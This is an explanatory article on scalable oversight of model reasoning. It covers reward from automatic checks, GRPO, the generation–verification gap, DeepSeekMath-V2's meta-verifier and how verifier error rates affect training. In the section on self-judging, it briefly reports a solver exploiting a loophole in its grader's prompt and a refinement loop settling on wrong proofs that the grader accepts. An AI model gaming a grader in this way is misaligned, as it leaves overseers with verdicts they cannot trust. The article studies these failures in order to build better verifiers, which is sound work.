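# Scalable Oversight of Model Reasoning Without Human-Graded Feedback

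## What does it mean to check a model's reasoning without human grades?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. Developers improve such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, something judges the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. People can judge short and easy work, but much of what models now write is long and difficult. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to check solutions, both their own and others', without a person grading how well they check.

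### One problem and one wrong solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) compared two checkers on the following problem. A sequence starts 1, 2, 3, ..., 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. What is the largest integer that does not exceed the limit of the sequence?

The *generator*, the model (or the role of a model) that writes solutions, took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2020 terms, 1010.5, and answered 1010. This is wrong, though it sounds right because repeated averaging seems like it should lead to the plain average. Each later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it, so the first term enters only one later average, while the 2020th enters 2020. The limit weights each starting term by that count, which gives (1² + 2² + … + 2020²) / (1 + 2 + … + 2020) = 1347.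 Similarly, with a window of two terms, the sequence 1, 2, 1.5, 1.75, 1.625, … settles near 1.667, above the plain average of 1.5.

A *verifier* is the model, role or program that judges a solution. Its *verdict* is a decision to accept or reject the solution, and its *critique* is a written account of what is wrong. Here an untrained verifier (Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, checking its own output) accepted the answer 1010. A verifier that Wu and Raghunathan had trained rejected it. Its critique correctly identified the mistake as assuming that the limit equals the average of the first 2020 terms, but did not explain which terms weigh more.

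A verifier's critique can also contradict its verdict. On a counting problem, the untrained verifier rejected a wrong answer of 54, but its critique concluded that 54 was correct. The verdict was right, but a generator could not use the critique to improve its answer.

A *reference solution* is an answer or worked solution, known to be correct, that comes with the problem. Here it is 1347, so a checker can tell that 1010 is wrong by comparing the two numbers, without doing any mathematics.

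A generator's *pass@1* on a problem is the chance that one attempt is correct, and its *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@8 of about 34%. In practice both figures are estimates. Wu and Raghunathan sorted problems by pass@1 over 32 attempts and labelled those with no successes "Hardest", but a problem that the model solves 1% of the time would still have about a 72% chance of landing in that group. A high pass@k is also of little use without a verifier that can pick out a correct attempt.

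### Why people cannot grade it all

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes two practical obstacles to human oversight: frequent evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well.

It is easy to underestimate how much work human grading takes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an early and influential project in training models on mathematics, sampled 64 solutions per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions. One pass over that pool would produce about nine million solutions. At one minute per solution, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to grade them.

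A minute is also nowhere near enough for the hardest material. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on that event, argues that people should still read and referee the 166-page proof in the traditional way, even though it comes with a machine-checkable certificate. Few mathematicians could do so, and they have other things to read. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes the resulting backlog in an online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several of the people who submitted one said that they were not qualified to check it.

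Skipping the check is risky. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an automated error-finder on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one that OpenAI's internal models had missed. A mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a theorem, but someone has to check whether it does.

Expert grading still works in small numbers. Tao cites the second batch of First Proof, a test built on research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the work of four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. The experts had only a few dozen solutions to grade, compared with the nine million in a training run.

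This difficulty is usually called *scalable oversight*. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the term goes back to Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it in 2016 to mean the effective use of limited human oversight in training. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) shifted the emphasis from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability, describing the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Proposals include debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

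### Learning from an automatic check

For problems with a known answer, a program can do the grading. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project in openly documented model training, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training on such a check. Given a problem x and a solution y, the check v(x, y) returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average of

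v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The Tulu 3 team assembled about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions whose constraints a program can test. For the simplest mathematics problems, the check pulls the final number out of the solution and compares it with the known one.

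So the check grades the reasoning only indirectly, through the answer. A solution that reaches 1347 through two errors that cancel out gets the full reward, while a sound argument with a slip in its last line gets none.

The reward still has to become a change in the model. The most common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of n solutions to the same problem, each solution i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method computes an *advantage* for each:

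Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, and correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

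If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so training code commonly adds a tiny constant to it before dividing, and every advantage comes out as 0. The model then learns nothing from the problem, although the eight attempts take as much computing as any others. Eight correct attempts have the same effect, but that matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

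*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves how the update depends on the number of correct attempts in a group. With k correct attempts out of n, the update is the contrast between the average correct and the average wrong attempt, multiplied by √(k(n − k)) / n. In a group of eight, that factor is 0.5 when four attempts are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none are. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n are correct or all are wrong, leaving no update, is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore learns nothing from about two-thirds of its groups of eight.

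Silent groups are common. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight, including all-correct groups. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, counted only all-wrong groups and found that more than 35% of problems produced them during training runs of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, calls the problems that a model practically never solves within a group a "dead zone". In Beliaev's experiments, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems, even with 16 attempts at each. These models are small, and a stronger one would solve more of the same problems. But its developer will want to train it on harder problems, so it can have a dead zone too.

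A tutor who read eight failed attempts at the sequence problem could say a lot about what went wrong, particularly if all eight contained the same mistake about the window. A critique can convey this feedback, which is lost when each attempt only receives a reward of zero.

### The verification–refinement loop

The standard way to put critiques to use is a *verification–refinement loop*. In Wu and Raghunathan's formulation, a generator G and a verifier V take turns on a problem x. (The sign ∼ means "is a random sample from".)

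1. The generator writes an initial solution, y₀ ∼ G(· | x).
2. In round r, the verifier reads the problem and the latest solution and returns a verdict and a critique, (vᵣ, fᵣ) ∼ V(· | x, yᵣ₋₁).
3. If the verdict is "reject", the generator revises with the critique in view, yᵣ ∼ G(· | x, yᵣ₋₁, fᵣ), and the next round begins.
4. The loop stops at the first "accept", or after R rounds.

G and V can be separate models or one model with two prompts. Wu and Raghunathan ran up to 20 rounds. The verifier never sees the reference solution, because a user with a new problem would not have one.

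Because of the stopping rule, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections have different consequences. A wrong acceptance is final because it ends the loop. On the sequence problem, the untrained verifier accepts in round 1, and the user receives the wrong answer, 1010. A wrong rejection sends a correct solution back to the generator, which may introduce an error or leave the solution unchanged. If the verifier never accepts a solution, the loop runs out of rounds and the last revision becomes the final answer.

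The four steps don't change the model's parameters. The loop uses more computation on a single problem, and it becomes part of training only when a developer rewards the generator or the verifier based on what happens in it.

### What people still supply

*Human-graded feedback* means people's judgments of individual solutions or critiques, which developers use as training labels. For example, according to Wu and Raghunathan, DeepSeekMath-V2's training relied on human annotations of the quality of critiques. Training without human-graded feedback removes only these labels. People still write most of the problems and the answers or tests that go with them, decide what the model is for, and audit the result. Self-trained verification, Wu and Raghunathan's method of teaching a verifier using reference solutions, doesn't require people to grade critiques, but it does require problems that a person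 or machine has already solved.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) sorts the possible approaches into five levels, according to what people must keep providing while the model learns.

| Level | Name | What happens during learning |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Per-instance human supervision | People supply an answer, preference or judgment for every training problem |
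| L1 | Human-grounded evaluation | A reusable judge, such as a reward model or a scoring rubric, applies people's criteria to many attempts |
| L2 | Reward beyond human evaluation | Rewards come from the model itself, from available references or from an environment; most problems still come from outside |
| L3 | Experience beyond human design | The learning process also generates or selects its own problems and environments, within goals and limits that people set |
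| L4 | Autonomous co-evolution | Feedback, problems and model adapt to one another; people keep to intent, safety constraints and independent oversight |

The ladder classifies sources of supervision, so one training pipeline can occupy several levels. A high level does not mean that a model is capable or reliable. When RLVR uses a separate human-written answer for each problem, Yang and colleagues put it at L0 because every new problem requires a new answer, even though no person grades the model's attempts. A method can therefore avoid human grading and still rely heavily on human-supplied supervision.

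At L2, Yang and colleagues distinguish three sources of evidence for a reward, and the sequence problem can illustrate all of them.

Evidence from the *model* includes its confidence and the agreement among its answers. If six of eight attempts give the wrong answer 1010, training that rewards agreement reinforces the mistake. Evidence from a *reference* comes from comparing an attempt with material known to be correct. A reference answer of 1347 would show that 1010 is wrong, but this check only works if someone already has that answer.

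Evidence from an *environment* is an observable consequence, such as the output of a program or the acceptance of a formal proof. A short program could compute a few hundred thousand terms of the sequence and show that they settle near 1347, which rules out 1010 without any stored answer. This check can still fail. The limit is exactly 1347, so a tiny rounding error could make the program compute 1346.9999 and return 1346 as "the largest integer that does not exceed the limit." The program would then reject every correct solution until the programmer noticed the error.

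## Why is verification argued to be what limits self-improvement?

Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the next gains on hard reasoning problems may come from training models to verify, and then training generators with the help of those verifiers. The argument has four steps:

1. A model improves from attempts that something has judged, whether in training or in a verification–refinement loop.
2. Without outside help, models judge their own work poorly.
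3. Making a model better at solving problems does little to make it better at judging solutions.
4. Further work on generation therefore runs into a limit that poor judging imposes, and training the verifier is where gains remain.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reach a similar view after surveying 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. They describe the evaluator (anything that turns an attempt into a quality signal) as the bottleneck that recurs in every branch of the field. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests and program execution, then learned judges, and last a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. Systems with more reliable evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and it has a confounder,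 because the reliable evaluators are mostly in mathematics and code, where models also have plenty of good training material.

Few people dispute that models learn from judged attempts, but optimisation can fail even with a sound verifier. The survey describes training runs on code, reported by Lin, in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to nearly zero, even though the reward came from a genuine automatic check.

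### Measuring what judging adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the *generation–verification gap* its formal definition. Let J(f) be the average score of a generator f, which is simply its accuracy when each answer is right or wrong. A verifier g scores the generator's answers, and a filter keeps those that score well. The gap is the improvement that the filter brings:

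gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, so accuracy is 25%. If the verifier accepts both correct attempts and three of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted attempts is 40% and the gap is 15 percentage points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gap of zero, and one that accepts plausible wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative gap. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain from judging its own attempts.

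Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 15 / 75, or 20%. The adjustment matters for strong models because a generator with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, however well it judges.

If the model then trains on the filtered answers, its accuracy should rise by about the size of the gap, minus any loss from imitating them imperfectly. A model with no gap therefore cannot improve by learning from its own judgments.

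Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per problem from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On grade-school word problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every method of judging. When the models reasoned before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. When the researchers paired different generators and verifiers, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because the stronger generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

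Some tasks and models show little or no gap. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one point for every Qwen-2 model tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Checking a remembered fact takes much the same knowledge as remembering it. Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, since anyone who knows the rules can check a finished grid, but a particular model may still be unable to check one. On small four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models gained anything from filtering. It added 17 points to Qwen-2 72B's 8.8% accuracy, while the 7B model had no gap.

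The gap also shrinks as models train on their own filtered answers. When Song and colleagues took Qwen-1.5 models through rounds of answering, filtering and training, the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k fell for large k, which means the models had lost some of their rare correct answers. Song and colleagues suspect that the models misjudged those answers as incorrect and filtered them out.

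### A model of the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict where self-improvement training levels off. They tracked two measures of uncertainty, both of which are better when lower. The solver's uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to a single answer it generates. The verifier's uncertainty, Uᵥ, is the same quantity for the best of several answers. To pick the best, the model scores its answers, discards those with low scores, and keeps the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty per token.

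The gap is G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, and the central assumption is that this gap drives improvement in both:

dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)  and  dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t counts passes through the training data, and α and β are the rates at which solver and verifier improve. The constants k and b come from approximating the driving force with a straight line. Sun and colleagues assume that the verifier starts ahead and that the solver improves faster, so α > β. Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards b/k, where improvement stops, and the solver levels off at

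Uₛ(∞) = Uₛ(0) − α(G(0) − b/k) / (α − β)

With α = 2, β = 1 and b = 0, a solver that starts at 10 with a verifier that starts at 8 levels off at 6. If the verifier starts one unit better, at 7, the solver levels off two units better, at 4. If training works this way, there is a strong reason to invest in verifiers.

Oddly, however, the formula implies that a solver that starts at 12 with the verifier at 8 also ends at 4, overtaking the solver that started at 10. Sun and colleagues present the benefit of a larger starting gap as support for the theory, but that benefit is plausible only when the larger gap comes from a better verifier. It is safer to use the equations to describe one training run than to compare runs with different starting points.

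Sun and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small open model, for ten rounds, and its accuracy on the training portion of a set of competition problems rose from 30% to 45%. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in its uncertainty. But many processes that level off look exponential, so a good fit is weak evidence about the cause. The uncertainty measures would also improve if the model grew more confident in wrong answers.

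Sun and colleagues tested the theory more directly by strengthening the verifier from outside, replacing some of the self-selected answers with answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On the competition problems, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On grade-school problems, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8 points, respectively. The effects are mostly in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small.

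### How well do models judge their own work?

The best-known evidence that models judge their own answers poorly comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

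Earlier work had reported that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues traced much of that benefit to the use of known answers to stop the loop once the model was right. With this help, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. Some of the rise comes from the procedure itself, which never lets the model change a correct answer. Still, Huang and colleagues concluded from the comparison that the models couldn't tell which of their answers needed changing.

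These models are long obsolete, and nobody had trained them for the task. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to check their work as they reason. System builders have also changed their approach, and according to Chen, Wang and Qu, almost every new system in their sample ties its critiques to something external, such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

However, in tests published in 2026, models were still weak at judging their own answers without help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared verification strategies of varying strictness and found that all of them changed answers from correct to wrong more often than from wrong to correct. Over successive rounds, the models flagged more of their errors but recognised fewer of their correct answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also builds on Huang and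 colleagues' result by comparing models.

Loops can also fail by accepting too much. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies pipelines in which one copy of a model writes a proof and another grades it. It uses the term *cognitive well* for a loop that settles on a wrong proof that both copies consider basically correct. Its main example is a pipeline that Huang and Yang published in 2025. Other researchers tested this pipeline on 30 difficult olympiad-style problems, and on 28 of them its own grader gave a proof full marks five times in a row. A grader that had a human solution for comparison judged most of those proofs completely wrong.

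Dang and colleagues found that part of the problem was a loophole in the grader's prompt, which the solver was exploiting. But they also suspect a more general cause. The solver revises its proof each round in response to the grader's objections, so the final proof is one in which that grader finds nothing wrong. Wu and Raghunathan saw a similar pattern with an untrained verifier, whose scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stayed flat.

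Dang and colleagues warn against using the grader's score to measure progress, even when its final verdicts are sound. A promising new idea can lower a proof's score by exposing new gaps. A grader that can't solve the problem also can't reliably tell a small gap from a fatal one.

Their remedy, which involves no training, is to extract a doubtful claim from the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model that haven't seen the surrounding argument. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove its negation. If a copy proves the negation, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach. This method helps, which suggests that the judge's weakness comes partly from having just read the surrounding argument, and not only from limited ability.

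### Does learning to solve teach a model to judge?

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it a good judge of solutions. If it did, nobody would need to train verifiers separately. For each of three small Qwen2.5 models, they trained one copy only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge solutions, each for 1,000 steps with GRPO.

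In each step for the judging copy, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each solution by comparing its answer with the known one. The experimenters discarded malformed solutions and any problem on which all attempts had failed. From the rest they drew a varied batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, since a model could otherwise do well by always giving the more common verdict. The model then judged each solution and received a reward when its verdict matched the label. No person graded the solutions, but every problem needed a known answer.

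The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on solutions that another model had written, and the percentage of problems solved, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model size | Judging, untrained | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
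| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The results for the two smaller models fit the argument well. Training to solve left the 1.5B model's judging unchanged and made the 3B model's worse. At 7B the difference nearly disappears: training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, and training to judge improved it by 5.0. Three models from one family can't establish a trend, but the asymmetry could well be limited to small models. However, Wu and Raghunathan found that reinforcement learning on an 8B generator improved its self-verification only marginally, which is some evidence against that explanation.

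More surprisingly, the models trained only to judge answers were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. On the MATH500 benchmark, though, neither kind of training helped the smallest model much. Its score from a majority vote over its own answers was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Some individual results also differ much more than the averages do. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7B model scored 18.1% after training to solve but only 11.7% after training to judge.

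The judging copies wrote much shorter solutions. At 7B parameters, they used about a quarter as many tokens for nearly the same average accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models checking their work at better times and writing fewer passages that look like checking but change nothing.

Alternating between training to solve and training to judge gave averages of 22.7% at 1.5B, 29.4% at 3B and 40.3% at 7B. These were the best results, though training only to judge did just as well at 3B. The gain over training only to solve was 1 to 2.5 points, which is useful but modest for something that might be the next frontier. The method also discards every problem on which all attempts fail, and ordinary training most needs help with those problems. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, it doesn't teach a model to explain what is wrong.

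### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier that people taught

Proofs are harder to judge automatically because there is often no final answer to compare. The leading system that learns from a trained proof verifier, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), depends on human grades at several points.

They began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. These scores were the first human grades in the system. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with a reward of

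1 − |predicted score − expert score|

provided that its output had the right format.

This reward doesn't measure whether the listed problems are real. If the experts gave a proof 0, a verifier that also predicts 0 gets full marks, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's critiques as well, on the same three-point scale. They used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, a model that judges whether a critique describes real problems and whether those problems justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented flaw earned nothing.

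The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, so the rise may partly reflect training towards its particular standards.

Meta-verification relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the same reason for the design of OSVerify, Nie and colleagues' error-finder. One agent proposes as many possible errors as it can, and another checks each one and dismisses false alarms.

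Next, Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a generator. The generator writes a proof and then assesses it, and its reward (again assuming the right format) is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is high only if the generator's predicted score is close to the verifier's and the meta-verifier approves of the generator's critique. A flawed proof that deserves 0 receives no reward if the generator rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the generator correctly explains the flaw. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The reward is therefore higher for admitting an error than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it.

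As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. At first people did the labelling, with the verifier's critiques to help them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports a problem, several times over, and a majority vote decides whether the problem is real.
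3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a 1. In the remaining cases the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Repetition helps because one reading can miss an error that another catches. If each analysis independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But they all come from the same model, so repetition won't reveal a flaw that this model never notices. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments. Still, the procedure extends what experts had already taught the verifier, and it couldn't have started without them.

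The finished system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs too. For the hardest problems, the system started with a pool of 64 candidate proofs, each with 64 analyses, and refined them for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore reflect both the verifier's training and a lot of computing.

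Expert grades remain common in this kind of work. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof verifier trained on about 2,000 of them. Its developers chose the most informative proofs for the experts to grade, and most of these proofs were flawed. This could have made the verifier reject too many proofs, so the developers repaired some of the flawed ones and added them as correct examples.

### Could stronger models or formal checkers do the judging?

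Formal checkers solve only part of the verification problem. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can train against it without learning from false proofs. But someone has to express the problem in Lean's language first, and Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question that a person asked. Misreadings are also hard for models to catch. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes a system for proving theorems in Lean. Self-verification cut its minor computational errors in algebra and number theory from nine to four, but did little about misread problem statements in combinatorics. Much reasoning outside mathematics has no formal version.

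The case for simply using stronger models is more convincing. Dang and colleagues ran their pipeline on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, and scored 87.6% on the 30 olympiad-style problems at about $9 per problem. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 61.9% at an estimated $3,000. Gemini's newer base model gives it an advantage in that comparison, but they also ran the pipeline on DeepSeek-V3.2, a close relative of the model from which DeepSeekMath-V2 started. It scored 66.7% with the pipeline and 15.2% in a single attempt. The 66.7% came from an automatic grader, so a lead of a few points over DeepSeekMath-V2 means little. Still, an ordinary model in a well-organised pipeline did about as well as a model that had gone through expensive verifier training.

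This is a serious objection to the last step of the argument, but not to the earlier ones. Verification can be the bottleneck even if training a verifier isn't the only way to improve it. On easier problems, Dang and colleagues' solver prompt scored 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.92 for the older pipeline's prompt. They conclude that most of their gain comes from grading and from testing claims in isolation, which are both forms of verification.

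Written critiques may be less essential than judging itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) mentions Nomos, a system that achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam without ever sending a critique back for revision. Nomos still depends on judging, because it writes many proofs in parallel, scores them and consolidates the results.

Stronger models may also become good judges without special training. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the relative gap grew with pre-training, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the 7B model learned to judge while it practised solving problems. But a stronger generator makes errors that are harder to find, and its developer will give it harder problems. Even OpenAI's internal models missed mistakes that Nie and colleagues' error-finder caught.

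A further difficulty is that a verifier trained without human grades still needs a training signal. Wu and Raghunathan get it from reference solutions. Chen, Wang and Qu ask whether this kind of self-training escapes the circularity or only moves it, and they consider this the most consequential open question in that line of research.

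## How accurate must a verifier be before a model can learn from it?

A verifier that learns without human grades will make mistakes, and there is no single threshold for how many are too many when a developer trains a generator on its verdicts. The threshold depends on whether the developer uses the verdicts to compare attempts or to pick out good ones, and on whether the generator can learn to trigger the mistakes.

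A verifier's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. The difference between them,

J = TPR − FPR,

measures how well the verdicts separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a J of 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. If a verifier accepts wrong solutions more readily than correct ones, J is negative.

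Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, so that J = 0.5. Real verifiers can be about this good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of competition problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.5. A rule-based checker in the same study rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.9.

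### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when GRPO, the method that compares attempts within a group, relies on an imperfect verifier. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR, and a wrong one does so with probability FPR, so the average rewards of the two kinds of attempt differ by J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. On average, the advantage of a correct attempt therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, p then changes at the rate

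dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The last factor is small when nearly all attempts are correct or nearly all are wrong, because there is little to compare.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p rises towards 1, and if J is negative, p falls towards 0. If J is zero, p changes only through sampling noise. As long as J is positive, verifier errors slow learning but don't change the value p approaches.

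The derivation assumes that rewards are 0 or 1, that training takes small steps, and that p starts between 0 and 1. It also assumes that errors are random, meaning that the verifier is as likely to accept one wrong solution as any other. It leaves out the KL penalty that many developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. With the penalty, training settles at an accuracy between 0 and 1 that depends on J, so verifier errors can lower the model's final accuracy as well as slow training.

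Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the problems' test suites as correct, then flipped some at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Solved on first attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
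| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction well. It is less clear whether noisy training eventually catches up, because each run stopped after two passes through the problems, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. They also suspect that a technical problem contributed to the collapse at J = −0.1. The software gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded the length limit, which could have pushed the effective J even lower.

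The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because σ depends on the kind of error. The formula implies that, for the same J, false positives slow learning more than false negatives while the model gets fewer than half of its attempts right, and that false negatives slow it more above one half. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) provides another data point near one half. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% after training with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

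This matters most on hard problems. Rad and colleagues say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training required, which is true when half of the attempts are correct. But if only 2% are correct, the example verifier's false positives raise σ from 0.14 to 0.41, and by the same formula learning is about six times slower than with a perfect verifier.

### When most accepted solutions are wrong

A verifier's *precision* is the share of the solutions it accepts that are correct:

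precision = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem are correct. The example verifier accepts 14 of these and 196 of the 980 wrong ones, so its precision is about 7%. If 500 of the attempts were correct, it would accept 350 correct and 100 wrong solutions, for a precision of 78%. Its J is 0.5 in both cases. To reach a much higher precision on the hard problem, the verifier needs a far lower false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.01, it would accept about 10 wrong solutions alongside the 14 correct ones, and its precision would be 59%.

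*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in real verifiers. Programming problems often come with a few public tests, which every correct program passes but some wrong ones pass too. When Qwen3-4B wrote the programs, the tests accepted 12.1% of the wrong ones on one benchmark, TACO, and 8.7% on another, CodeContests, so J was about 0.9 on both. Yet 64.5% of the accepted programs were wrong on TACO, compared with 20.7% on CodeContests, mainly because the TACO problems were harder for the model. These figures imply that about 6% of all attempts were correct on TACO and about 25% on CodeContests.

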